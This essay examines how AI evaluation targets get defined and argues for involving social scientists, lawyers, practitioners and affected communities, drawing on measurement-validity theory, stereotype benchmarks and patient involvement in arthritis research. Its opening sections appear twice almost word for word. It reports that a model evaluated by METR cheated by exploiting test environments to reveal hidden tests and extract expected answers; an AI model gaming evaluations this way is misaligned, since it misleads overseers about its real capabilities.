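# Who Decides What an AI Evaluation Measures: Involving People from Outside Machine Learning

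## What are people disagreeing about when they dispute an AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation is an attempt to find out what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how it affects people. Companies, governments and researchers use evaluations to decide whether to release, restrict or redesign a system. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a rule for turning the system's answers into a score.

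Nobody can measure an AI system's "reasoning", "fairness" or "danger" directly, so somebody first has to decide what the word will mean in the test and which observable things will count as signs of it. The score depends on these decisions, even though it can look like a plain fact about the system. Machine-learning researchers usually make them among themselves, and often don't write them down. There is a growing body of work on how social scientists, lawyers, working professionals and the people whom AI systems affect could take part.

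A result from June 2026 illustrates how much they can matter. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its "50% time horizon". As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take humans from a few minutes to a day, records how consistently it finishes each one, and calculates the length of task that it completes half the time. A horizon of ten hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a person ten hours.

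Sol cheated, and METR detected this more often than with any public model it had evaluated in the same setup. METR defines cheating as any attempt to do better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that would reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

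METR's standard rule marks such attempts as failures, and under that rule Sol's horizon came to about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Marking the same attempts as successes pushed the figure beyond 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks and far outside the range in which METR trusts its own tasks. Throwing the attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval running from 13 hours to 11,400. All three figures come from the same data. METR considers none of them robust, and it fell back on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, together with the long-term trend, to judge that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of that review.)

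So a reader who wants to know how capable Sol is at software work first has to decide whether completing a task by a forbidden method counts as being able to do it.

### From a word to a number

Political scientists have had this kind of trouble for decades with words such as "democracy". *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) sets out a four-level framework for getting from such a word to a score. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for generative AI, which produces text, images and the like.

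The top level is the background concept, which is everything people mean by a word before anyone narrows it. The second is the systematized concept, the explicit definition chosen for measurement, including the observable signs that count. The third is the measurement instrument, the procedure that produces the scores, such as a test set, a guide for human annotators, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories), or a rubric (a list of written criteria for marking an output). The bottom level is the measurements.

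Four processes connect the levels. Systematization narrows the background concept into a definition. Operationalization turns the definition into an instrument, and application uses that instrument on data. Interrogation checks whether the instrument and its scores should be believed. In practice developers go back and forth between these processes, because a definition that seemed fine at first may turn out to be too expensive or awkward to measure.

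Suppose a company wants to know how much text its chatbot produces that demeans social groups. The background concept is too broad to measure, because it covers every social group and every idea anyone has of what it means to demean one.

The company might therefore restrict itself to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It might also adopt a definition from the research literature, such as text that carries dehumanizing or offensive associations or threatens people's sense of security or dignity. That is still too loose, since two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a given sentence threatens somebody's dignity. Wallach and colleagues go a step further and list linguistic patterns drawn from research on language and society:

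- equating a group with an animal
- advocating that people treat the group like animals
- equating the group with an inanimate object
- noting qualities of the group that resemble those of an object
- equating the group with a disease or disorder

Each pattern gets a variable, which social scientists call an indicator. Its value is the number of times the pattern occurs in one chatbot output. Adding up the values gives a score for that output, and adding up the scores of many outputs gives a total for the set. The company has a systematized concept only once it has defined these variables and how to add them up.

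The method of adding up the patterns is also part of the definition. A plain sum gives every pattern the same weight, so an output that twice likens older people to furniture scores 2, while an output that once proposes penning them up like cattle scores 1. Many people would find that ranking absurd even if every pattern were counted correctly.

The list of patterns also doesn't require counting occurrences. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and shorter version of the argument, used the same patterns but had a classifier mark each one as present or absent. Suppose one output repeats a single pattern five times and another contains three different patterns once each. Counting occurrences gives them scores of 5 and 3, while counting the patterns present gives them 1 and 3, which reverses their ranking.

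Next the company has to build the instrument, and if it wants people to do the counting, it must choose them. Sociolinguists are good at spotting linguistic patterns, but members of the three groups may notice things that the linguists miss. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, are probably the cheapest, but they may need more training. Whoever it picks, the company has to write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, train the annotators, and run pilot studies to find ambiguities in the guidelines.

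The company must also decide which outputs to annotate. If it wants to know what an ordinary user is likely to come across, it should sample from ordinary use. If it wants material for building safeguards, it may prefer outputs that people obtained by deliberately provoking the chatbot. Results from the two samples measure different things, even if the definition and annotators are identical. Sampling is harder for a chatbot that hasn't been released, because there is no use to sample from. Replaying old conversations from another product doesn't work properly, since what users type depends on the replies they have just received. Developers increasingly simulate users instead, and they should then provide evidence that the simulated users resemble real ones.

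### Quarrels about the definition and quarrels about the instrument

These levels make it easier to say what a given dispute is about. In a conceptual debate, people disagree about whether the chosen definition is the right one, while in an operational debate they disagree about whether the instrument measures that definition well.

People often confuse disagreements about a definition with disagreements about how it was applied. Suppose an index gives Mexico 5 points out of 10 for democracy in the years before 2000, when the long-dominant party lost the presidency. A critic who says 5 is too high might mean that the index defines democracy as holding elections, which is too thin a definition. Or the critic might accept the definition but believe the coders misjudged the elections. Better data on the elections would answer the second complaint but not the first.

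METR writes that its result for Sol depends heavily on the "detection and treatment of cheating attempts". Detection is an operational question. If METR's reviewers miss some of the cheating, the 11.3 hours is too high even by METR's own definition. The wording of prompts and task instructions is operational too, and METR suspects it influences how often a model cheats. Treatment is a conceptual question, at least when the choice is between counting the attempts as failures and counting them as successes, because it determines what "completing a task" means. Discarding the attempts avoids that choice but damages the sample. It left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is a large part of why the interval around 71 hours is so wide.

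Looking back on his work with Collier, Adcock holds that it is a mistake to call a definition true or false in a conceptual debate. He thinks researchers choose among reasonable definitions and should defend their choice by their goals and research context, while accepting that people with other goals will sensibly choose differently. On this view, METR's standard rule is easy to defend for a reader who wants to know what work Sol can do within the rules. A reader who worries about what a model might achieve by ignoring rules has some reason to look at the other count, although extracting an answer from a test environment is poor evidence that a model could do seven weeks of real work.

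The pragmatic view is harder to accept when a concept carries a value judgment. Such concepts are often contested, meaning that informed people disagree about how to define them properly. Wallach and colleagues (2024) give the example of hate speech. One definition, which they trace to YouTube's policy, covers speech that promotes violence. Another, from political philosophy, covers speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing in society. A text that calls a minority subhuman without urging anyone to hurt them can meet the second definition but not the first. A platform may have good practical reasons for using the narrower definition, but people in the minority can still object that it leaves out what matters most to them. Saying that the platform had different goals is a weak reply to people who have to live with the result.

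### What happens when developers skip the definition

Wallach and colleagues say that developers in machine learning often appear to go straight from the background concept to an instrument. Their main examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping in language models.

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2021) defines a stereotype as an over-generalized belief about a group of people, such as the belief that Asians are good at math. Each test item presents a context and three ways to fill it in or continue it: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and one that makes no sense. A survey, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), describes the benchmark as widely used and counts 16,995 items built from 321 target terms, 149 of them about race and only 12 about religion.

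*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) uses nine categories, narrowed down from a US government list of protected characteristics. Crowdworkers in the United States wrote a sentence about a disadvantaged group that either expressed or violated a clear stereotype, then copied the sentence, replacing the group with an advantaged one. In one pair, the first sentence is "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics", and the second replaces "trailer parks" with "mansions". The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model assigns the higher likelihood to the more stereotyping sentence. A model that had absorbed no American stereotypes of these kinds should score 50%. The three models the team tested, all standard at the time, scored 60.5%, 64.1% and 67.0%.

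It is hard to say what these numbers measure, even though they look precise. For example, calling stereotypes "over-generalized" doesn't settle whether a statistically true generalization about a group is a stereotype, because the term doesn't specify how general is too general. Wallach and colleagues point out that crowdworkers without an explicit definition had to rely on their own understandings, which may contradict each other on this point. The final score then combines several unwritten definitions.

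Nangia and colleagues did check their data. Five more annotators reviewed each pair, and the team kept it only if at least three of the six people, including the writer, agreed that it was valid. This removed 490 of the original 2,000 pairs. When the team ran the same kind of check on samples from both benchmarks, 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples passed, compared with 62% of the StereoSet examples. They also acknowledge that their data represent only what people in the United States widely recognize as bias. I would not dismiss any of this, but agreement among crowdworkers doesn't establish that a pair is valid, because they may share a confused idea of what a stereotype is.

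## What are people disagreeing about when they dispute an AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation is an attempt to find out what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how it affects people. Companies, governments and researchers use evaluations to decide whether to release a system, restrict it or redesign it. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks or questions with a rule for marking the answers. Running a system through the benchmark produces a score.

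Qualities such as "reasoning", "fairness" and "danger" can't be measured directly, so somebody first has to decide what the word will mean in the test and which observable things will count as signs of it. The score depends on these decisions, even though it can look like a plain fact about the system. Machine-learning researchers usually make them among themselves, and often don't write them down. There is a growing body of work on how social scientists, lawyers, working professionals and the people whom AI systems affect could take part.

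A result from June 2026 illustrates how much the decisions can matter. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its "50% time horizon". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the testers give a model more than 100 coding tasks that take humans a few minutes to a day, record how consistently it finishes each one, and calculate the length of task that it completes half the time. Task length is measured in human working time, so a model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a job that would take a person ten hours.

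METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated in the same setup. METR counts an attempt to do better as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

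METR's standard rule marks such attempts as failures, and under that rule Sol's horizon came to about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Marking the same attempts as successes pushed the figure beyond 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks and far outside the range in which the testers trust their own tasks. Throwing the attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval running from 13 hours to 11,400. All three figures come from the same data. METR considers none of them robust, and it fell back on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, together with the long-term trend, to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of that review.)

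So a reader who wants to know how capable Sol is at software work must first decide whether completing a task by a method it forbids counts as being able to do it.

### From a word to a number

Political scientists have had this kind of trouble for decades with words such as "democracy". *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) set out a four-level framework for getting from such a word to a score. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and the like.

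The top level is the background concept, everything people mean by a word before anyone narrows it. The next level is the systematized concept, the explicit definition chosen for measurement, including the observable signs that count. The third is the measurement instrument, the procedure that produces the scores, such as a test set, a guide for human annotators, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories), or a rubric (a list of written criteria for marking an output). The bottom level is the measurements themselves.

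Four processes connect the levels. Systematization narrows the background concept into a definition. Operationalization turns the definition into an instrument, and application uses that instrument on actual data. Interrogation checks whether the instrument and its scores can be trusted. In practice, developers go back and forth between these processes, because a definition that seemed fine may turn out to be too expensive or awkward to measure.

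Suppose a company wants to know how much text its chatbot produces that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every social group and everyone's idea of what it means to demean one, so nobody can measure it.

The company might therefore restrict itself to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It might also adopt a definition from the research literature, such as text that carries dehumanizing or offensive associations or threatens people's sense of security or dignity. That is still too loose, since two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a given sentence threatens somebody's dignity. Wallach and colleagues go a step further and list linguistic patterns that researchers have used to recognize such text:

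- equating a group with an animal
- advocating that people treat the group like animals
- equating the group with an inanimate object
- noting qualities of the group that resemble those of an object
- equating the group with a disease or disorder

Each pattern gets a variable, which social scientists call an indicator. Its value is the number of times the pattern occurs in one output of the chatbot. Adding up the values gives a score for that output, and adding up the scores of many outputs gives a total for the set. The company has a systematized concept only after these steps.

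How the patterns are added up is also part of the definition. A plain sum gives every pattern the same weight, so an output that twice likens older people to furniture scores 2, while an output that once proposes penning them up like cattle scores 1. Many people would find that ranking absurd, even if every pattern had been counted correctly.

The list of patterns can also be used without counting occurrences. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and shorter version of the argument, uses the same patterns but has a classifier mark each one as present or absent. If one output repeats a single pattern five times and another contains three different patterns once each, counting occurrences ranks the first output higher (5 to 3), but counting the patterns present ranks the second higher (3 to 1).

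Next the company has to build the instrument, and if it wants people to do the counting, it must choose whom to use. Sociolinguists are good at spotting linguistic patterns. Members of the three groups may notice things the linguists miss. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, are probably the cheapest, but they may need more training. Whoever it picks, the company then has to write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, train the annotators, and run pilot studies to find out where the guidelines are ambiguous.

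People can also disagree about which outputs to annotate. If the company wants to know what an ordinary user is likely to come across, it should sample from ordinary use. If it wants material for building safeguards, it may prefer outputs that people obtained by deliberately provoking the chatbot. The two samples measure different things, even if the definition and annotators are the same. Sampling is harder for a chatbot that the company has not yet released, because there is no use to sample from. Replaying old conversations from another product doesn't work properly, since what users type depends on the replies they have just received. Developers increasingly simulate users instead, and they should then provide some evidence that the simulated users resemble real ones.

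### Quarrels about the definition and quarrels about the instrument

Separating these levels makes it easier to say what a dispute is about. A conceptual debate is about whether the chosen definition is the right one, while an operational debate is about whether the instrument measures the concept, as defined, well.

People easily confuse the two. Suppose an index gives Mexico 5 points out of 10 for democracy in the years before 2000, when the long-dominant party lost the presidency. A critic who says 5 is too high might mean that the index defines democracy too thinly, as the holding of elections. Or the critic might accept the definition but believe the coders misjudged the elections. Better data on the elections would answer the second complaint but not the first.

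METR writes that its result for Sol depends heavily on the "detection and treatment of cheating attempts". Detection is operational. If the reviewers miss some of the successful cheating, the 11.3 hours is too high even by METR's own definition. The wording of prompts and task instructions, which METR believes can influence how often a model cheats, is also operational. Treatment is conceptual, at least when the choice is between counting an attempt as a failure and counting it as a success, because that choice settles what "completing a task" means. Discarding the attempts avoids that choice but damages the sample. It left METR with no data for several informative long tasks and with a hugely uncertain estimate.

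Looking back on his work with Collier, Adcock argues that scholars in a conceptual debate should stop judging definitions as true or false. They are choosing from a range of alternatives, and should defend their choice by their goals and research context while accepting that people with other goals will sensibly choose differently. On this view, the standard rule is easy to defend for a reader who wants to know what work Sol can do within the rules. A reader who worries about what a model might achieve by ignoring rules has some reason to look at the other count, although extracting an answer from a test environment is poor evidence that a model could do seven weeks of real work.

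The pragmatic view is attractive, but it is harder to accept when a concept carries a value judgment. Informed people often dispute the proper meaning of such concepts, as with hate speech, an example Wallach and colleagues used in 2024. One definition, which they trace to YouTube's policy, covers speech that promotes violence. Another covers speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing. A text that calls a minority subhuman without urging anyone to hurt them can fall outside the first definition but inside the second. A platform may have good practical reasons for using the narrower definition, but people in the minority can still object that it leaves out what matters most to them. Saying that the platform had different goals is a weak answer if they have to live with the result.

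### What happens when developers skip the definition

According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning developers often appear to jump straight from the background concept to an instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping in language models.

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2021) defines a stereotype as an over-generalized belief about a particular group of people, and gives as one example the belief that Asians are good at math. Each test item presents a context and three ways to fill it in or continue it: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and one that is unrelated or makes no sense. A survey, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), describes the benchmark as widely used and counts 16,995 items built from 321 target terms, 149 of them about race and only 12 about religion.

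Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) built *CrowS-Pairs* around nine categories narrowed down from a US government list of protected characteristics. They asked crowdworkers in the United States to write a sentence about a disadvantaged group that either expressed a clear stereotype or violated one, and then to copy the sentence with an advantaged group in its place. In one pair, the first sentence is "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics", and the second replaces "trailer parks" with "mansions". The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model assigns the more stereotyping sentence the higher likelihood, so a model that had absorbed no American stereotypes of these kinds should score 50%. The team tested three models that were widely used at the time, which scored 60.5%, 64.1% and 67.0%.

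It is hard to say what these precise-looking numbers measure. Calling stereotypes "over-generalized" doesn't settle whether a statistically true generalization about a group is a stereotype, because it leaves open how general is too general. Wallach and colleagues point out that crowdworkers without an explicit definition had to rely on their own understanding, and that these understandings may contradict each other on this point. The final score then combines several unwritten definitions.

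Nangia and colleagues did check their data. Five more annotators looked at each pair, and the team kept a pair only if at least three of the six people, counting its writer, agreed that it was valid. This removed 490 of the original 2,000 pairs. When the team gathered the same kind of judgments on samples from both benchmarks, 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples passed, compared with 62% for StereoSet. They also acknowledge that their data represent only what people in the United States widely recognize as bias. The checks are some evidence that the pairs are valid, but they measure only whether crowdworkers agree, and people who share a confused idea of a stereotype would agree too.

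The two teams also have an operational dispute over how to compute a model's preference. Nangia and colleagues say that StereoSet's method compares the probabilities of the words that differ between two sentences, so a name like John can score higher just because it occurs more often in the training text. Their own method takes the differing words as given and compares the probabilities of the words that the sentences share. They tried several formulas and kept the one that most reliably scored sensible sentences above nonsense. That seems a good way to choose a formula, but it can't establish whether a true generalization is a stereotype. *StereoDetect* (2025), a dataset that draws on social psychology, reworks part of StereoSet because of what it calls the benchmark's "many pitfalls".

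Tests of capability have the same problem. Education researchers disagree about what mathematical reasoning is, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about reasoning in general. The MATH benchmark is based on problem-solving ability, while FrontierMath is based on what AI might contribute to mathematical research. ReasonEval is used to evaluate the steps of a solution, including whether they are correct or redundant. A model that reaches the right answer by a muddled and repetitive route will do well on a test that marks final answers and badly on one that marks steps, so two accurate reports could reach opposite conclusions about its "mathematical reasoning". Wallach and colleagues grant that the developers of these benchmarks define what they are measuring to some extent, but find the definitions incomplete and mixed with practical matters such as where the problems came from. They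 also cite evidence that some scores correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a system's training data, which ought to have nothing to do with reasoning.

### Questions an outsider could ask about validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended concept. Developers often check an instrument against a set of labelled examples. This works well enough when everyone accepts the labels, but there is no universally accepted set for demeaning text. Wallach and colleagues therefore borrow seven kinds of evidence from the social sciences, some of which require no technical training.

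Face validity is whether the definition and the instrument look reasonable. Somebody glancing at the five patterns might notice that they leave out common slurs. This evidence is subjective and not enough on its own, but it takes little effort to gather and reveals embarrassing omissions.

Content validity concerns whether the definition captures the most important aspects of the background concept, and then whether the instrument follows the definition. A person with a disability might question the definition by asking, "Why doesn't it count when people call us inspirational?" Such a remark mentions no animal, object or disease, and it sounds like praise, so a developer without a disability could easily miss it. Knowledge that comes from belonging to a group or living in a situation, rather than from formal training, is called lived-experience expertise. An auditor might find a problem with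 the instrument, such as a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total. Finding that bug requires someone who can read the code, which is one reason outsiders tend to get further with definitions than with instruments.

Consequential validity concerns how measurement affects people. Samuel Messick, a specialist in educational testing, proposed in 1987 that consequences should be fundamental to validity. An outsider raising this issue asks, "What are you going to do with the score?" Even if the company counts without error, using its measurements to suppress demeaning text may also block a disabled user who wants help writing about the insults she has received. Choosing three groups also gives every other group lower priority.

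The other four forms of validity compare the scores with something else. Scores have convergent validity if they agree with trusted measures of the same or a similar concept, discriminant validity if they differ from measures of other concepts (mere hostility, say), predictive validity if they successfully forecast related events, and hypothesis validity if they agree with what researchers already know about the concept. When one of these checks fails, it is often unclear whether the definition or the instrument is at fault, which makes conceptual and operational debates harder to separate in practice than in theory. For some of these checks, Wallach and colleagues suggest trying a second instrument built on the same definition. If it passes where the first one failed, the first instrument is probably at fault.

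Researchers also disagree about whether a definition can be valid or invalid. Adcock and Collier wanted to keep measurement issues clearly separate from disputes about concepts. In 2024, Wallach and colleagues largely kept this separation and presented the seven forms as a way to make operational debates more rigorous, but their 2025 paper also applies the forms to definitions. On the older view, the complaint about "inspirational" is a request for a different definition, which the developer may decline, whereas on the newer view it is evidence that the measurement is defective.

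### Which outsiders

Researchers call the people who might raise such questions stakeholders. They are the people who use or regulate an AI system, are affected by it, or have expert knowledge of its setting. Social scientists know how to turn a vague term into indicators, and they know the earlier research that has tried to do so. Legal experts can say which distinctions matter in law, such as how much text a model must copy before it counts as having memorized a work. Domain practitioners, such as doctors, teachers or research mathematicians, know what competent work looks like in their job and whether a test resembles any of it. Affected communities bring expertise from lived experience. These groups overlap, so one person may bring several kinds of expertise.

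Wallach and colleagues state that a developer can use the framework without talking to social scientists or anyone else, though they advise such conversations when the scores will serve high-stakes purposes. A company could write an explicit definition of demeaning text, with indicators and a rule for adding them up, without asking anyone the text demeans. Interpretive social scientists, who study how people understand their own lives, have long complained about something similar in political science. Adcock recounts one of them, Frederic Schaffer, charging that scholars who construct definitions in this way favour the meanings important to themselves and ignore those of the people under study. Adcock answers critics with a related complaint by saying that he and Collier had allowed, if only briefly, that a definition may need to reflect the viewpoint of the people under study.

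## Why should people outside machine learning help define what is measured?

Outsiders can criticise a written definition of demeaning text more easily than an unwritten one, but writing it down gives the company no reason to invite them. People have made three arguments for inviting them.

The argument from knowledge is that people outside machine learning can see features of a concept that developers miss. The argument from values is that words such as "harm" and "well-being" involve moral judgments, and technical training doesn't qualify anyone to make those judgments for everybody else. The argument from legitimacy is that people should have a say in a measure that institutions will use to govern them.

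These reasons justify different things. Knowledge is an instrumental reason for including outsiders, so it applies only if they improve the measure. Legitimacy is a normative reason, based on a right to a say that holds even if the measure comes out no better. Values provide a bit of both kinds of reason. A company that only wants a better measure can interview a dozen well-informed people and stop when it hears nothing new. But if the people affected have a right to a say, correctly guessing what they would say doesn't excuse the company from including them.

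### What arthritis specialists left out

The argument from knowledge has three premises:

1. A good definition includes the features that matter most in what people mean by the concept.
2. People outside the development team know of some of these features, and the developers don't.
3. Outsiders can pass on what they know in a form that the team can use.

Medicine offers an unusually well-documented case. OMERACT (Outcome Measures in Rheumatology) is an informal international network that began in 1992 and holds a consensus conference every two years (Tugwell, Boers and colleagues, 2007, *OMERACT*). It recommends "core sets", each a minimum list of outcomes that every clinical trial for a disease should measure. The list for rheumatoid arthritis had seven items, including swollen joints, tender joints, pain and disability. Specialists had considered many other outcomes at the international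 meetings that produced the list, but Kirwan and Hewlett (2007, *Patient Perspective*) find no mention of fatigue at any of those meetings.

Patients first took part in a conference in 2002, when 11 people from seven countries joined a workshop with 41 of the other delegates. They said that well-being, fatigue and disturbed sleep mattered to at least some of them. Researchers then checked whether other patients felt the same. Patients in discussion groups at five British centres repeatedly brought up fatigue, and distinguished ordinary tiredness from a complete exhaustion that came with the disease. A Swedish study had broadly similar findings. In a questionnaire sent to 323 British patients, fatigue and well-being ranked below pain and independence but above joint symptoms, which the core set did cover.

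Researchers in Ireland asked 58 women with the disease to rate the importance of various symptoms, and the women rated pain highest. The researchers hadn't asked about fatigue. When they added it four years later, the women put it ahead of pain as the symptom they most wanted to see improve. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the women had lived with the disease for four more years and the questions may have differed slightly. But the researchers couldn't have learned how much fatigue mattered from the first set of answers, however carefully they analyzed them.

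The old core set included patients' own ratings of their pain and overall condition. Patients had supplied these ratings for years without any say in what they were asked to rate.

At the 2004 conference, 95% of voters agreed that fatigue was an important symptom, all of them wanted validated ways to measure it, and 86% agreed that it might belong in the core set after further work. It was added in 2006 and is still on OMERACT's list. *What have we learned from a decade of patient involvement in OMERACT* (Kirwan and de Wit, 2011) reports that trials now widely measure it. Before fatigue was added, a drug that calmed the joints but left people exhausted could have looked excellent on most of the core outcomes, whereas a trial that follows the current list also has to report the exhaustion.

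*The COMET Handbook*, a guide to developing core sets, describes a circularity that may explain why competent doctors missed fatigue. Developers often compile their list of candidate outcomes from published trials, so an outcome that the trial designers overlooked tends to stay overlooked. *Which patient-reported outcomes do rheumatology patients find important to track digitally?* raises another possibility, that doctors paid less attention to fatigue because they could do less about it. The pattern isn't limited to fatigue. For the *International Consortium for Health Outcome Measurement Set of Outcomes That Matter*, a working group reviewed 130 trial reports and 28 qualitative studies of inflammatory arthritis. The trials favoured clinical signs of disease, while the patients' list put less weight on these and covered more of the ways in which arthritis affects daily life. AI developers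 who look through existing benchmarks to decide what to measure next likewise risk repeating earlier omissions.

Researchers can ask lay people what should be measured without adopting their definitions as they stand, which are often too broad to measure ("well-being" is an example). In OMERACT, the patients widened the background concept, and the network then narrowed it with patients taking part, rather than copying their words into the core set. Researchers reviewed 23 scales used to measure fatigue in rheumatoid arthritis and found reasonable evidence of validity for six. Even one of those, the vitality section of a general health questionnaire, may measure something other than fatigue. Disturbed sleep, which the patients had raised at the same workshop, isn't on the rheumatoid arthritis list today.

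A better objection is that definitions have to stay fixed if scores are to be comparable. The core set was created to make them comparable. As OMERACT's *Rheumatoid Arthritis Working Group* explains, trials before 1994 measured such different things that it was hard to compare treatments. If every new group of patients could change the list, that problem would return.

Wallach and colleagues answer a related worry by saying that their framework standardizes the process of measurement, which makes it easier to see when two scores can be compared. That is true, but two teams can follow the same process and still arrive at different definitions, and then nobody should compare their scores.

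OMERACT's practice is a more useful answer. A core set is a minimum, so adding fatigue did not change the other seven outcomes, and a researcher can still compare swollen joints in a trial from 1998 with swollen joints in one from 2010. Revisions are also rare and deliberate. Researchers defined the first core set for psoriatic arthritis, a related disease, in 2006, and according to *Classification and Outcome Measures for Psoriatic Arthritis* they have worked since 2014 on an update that involves patients at every step. AI evaluators could similarly publish a separate score for each indicator and number the versions of the definition. Comparing results over time is harder when they publish only a total. If the company adds "calling disabled people inspirational" to its five patterns of demeaning text, every total may change, and it has to rescore the old outputs before it can say whether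 the chatbot has improved. This is extra work, but it's possible if the company kept the outputs.

### Words that describe and judge

Even if developers learned everything that patients or users know, they could still face a choice that the facts don't settle. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie called certain concepts "essentially contested" because using them involves endless disputes over their proper use. Philosophers also call concepts "thick" when they both describe and evaluate.

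*Democratising Measurement* (Alexandrova and Fabian, 2022) takes its definition of a thick concept from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. A concept is thick if facts guide whether it applies, applying it supports conclusions about what people ought to do, and interests or values determine which things fall under it. "Harm" meets all three conditions. Whether a chatbot's answer led someone to stop taking her medicine is a matter of fact. Calling the result a harm gives the company a reason to prevent it. And people's interests determine what counts as a harm, since stopping a medicine and being humiliated by a joke have little in common except that both are bad for somebody.

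The argument from values starts from the claim that nobody can define a thick concept without deciding, at least partly, what is good or bad for people. Expertise in machine learning or statistics gives nobody special authority over that decision. If the decision will also affect other people, they should take part in it. Someone might object that moral experts do have this authority. Alexandrova and Fabian don't quite deny that such experts exist, but they say that no definition of well-being is obviously superior to all others, that knowledge about it is spread among many people, and that scientists need some hubris to settle the matter alone.

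They see three options for a researcher with a thick concept. She can turn it into a technical term, as a biologist does when calling an animal anaemic by an agreed definition, without judging whether anaemia is bad. She can defend a value judgment of her own or one that her discipline shares. Or she can leave the judgment to a legitimate political process that includes the people affected.

Researchers who measure well-being by life satisfaction sometimes say they already include people, and call the measure democratic, because respondents judge their lives by whatever they consider important. Alexandrova and Fabian reply that nobody asked the respondents whether life satisfaction is what they mean by well-being, or whether a scale from 1 to 10 captures it. Similarly, before 2002 nobody had asked the arthritis patients whether the outcomes being measured were the ones that mattered to them.

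Alexandrova and Fabian still accept the technical option for highly theoretical research that is far from any application, and the in-house option when a result is so robust that it holds on any definition. AI evaluators can easily test for the second exception before they convene anybody, by computing a score under several reasonable definitions. If the conclusion stays the same, there is less to argue about. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol fails this test badly because it depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

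Some evaluation targets, such as response time in seconds, are technical enough to define without help from people outside machine learning. A machine-learning researcher might object that most targets are like this and leave little to contest. Wallach and colleagues argue that generative AI does subjective, human tasks, so many concepts in its evaluation are closely tied to people and society. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because their claim covers many concepts but not all.

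Even a narrow target such as regurgitation, in which a system reproduces pieces of its training data, can require judgment from people outside machine learning. Someone has to decide whether 30 tokens (words or fragments of words) are enough to count as a piece of training data or whether it takes 50, whether a close translation counts, and whether the test should cover anything that comes out in ordinary use or only what an adversary could extract efficiently. Disputes over copyright and privacy depend on these choices. Most members of the public would have little to say about token counts, but a copyright lawyer or a novelist might have a lot. Narrower targets tend to leave fewer people worth consulting, though only targets like response time leave none.

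Not everyone who favours involving outsiders accepts that the resulting definitions express values. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, want descriptions of real-world concepts to be "technical, neutral, collectively informed and unambiguous". They recommend engagement for instrumental reasons, such as revealing harmful effects before release and exposing hidden assumptions, and also mention public accountability. On Alexandrova and Fabian's account, a definition of abusive speech can be collectively informed and fairly unambiguous, but it can't be neutral. A team that promises neutrality will have trouble explaining why it preferred one group's view of abuse to another's.

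### A say for the people a measure governs

In political theory, legitimacy is whatever justifies the power of a state or institution over people. Institutions use measures to decide how to treat people, so whoever defines a measure shares in the institution's power. The argument from legitimacy is that this power needs a justification, and that giving the people subject to it a say can be part of that justification.

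Alexandrova and Fabian illustrate the danger with research on happiness in the UK. Economists identified mental illness as the strongest determinant of life satisfaction and recommended cognitive behavioural therapy as the most cost-effective policy. Such a finding can redirect welfare spending, and it can lead to coercion if the state makes therapy a condition of unemployment benefits. A claimant required to attend therapy could reasonably ask who decided that the policy should aim to raise life satisfaction.

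The last step of the argument is the most doubtful. People are subject to many measures they didn't help define, such as the kilogram, and don't seem wronged by this. Their claim to a say in the definition is plausible mainly when it contains a value judgment and somebody will act on the score. The claim is therefore weak for an exploratory benchmark that a few academics use, and much stronger for a harm score that determines what a popular chatbot will refuse to discuss.

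Alexandrova and Fabian tried to put the idea into practice with Turn2us, a British charity for people in financial hardship. The charity wanted to know what "thriving" means for its clients and how to track it. Alexandrova and Fabian call their method coproduction, in which clients, staff and researchers share the power to define the concept and the responsibility for it.

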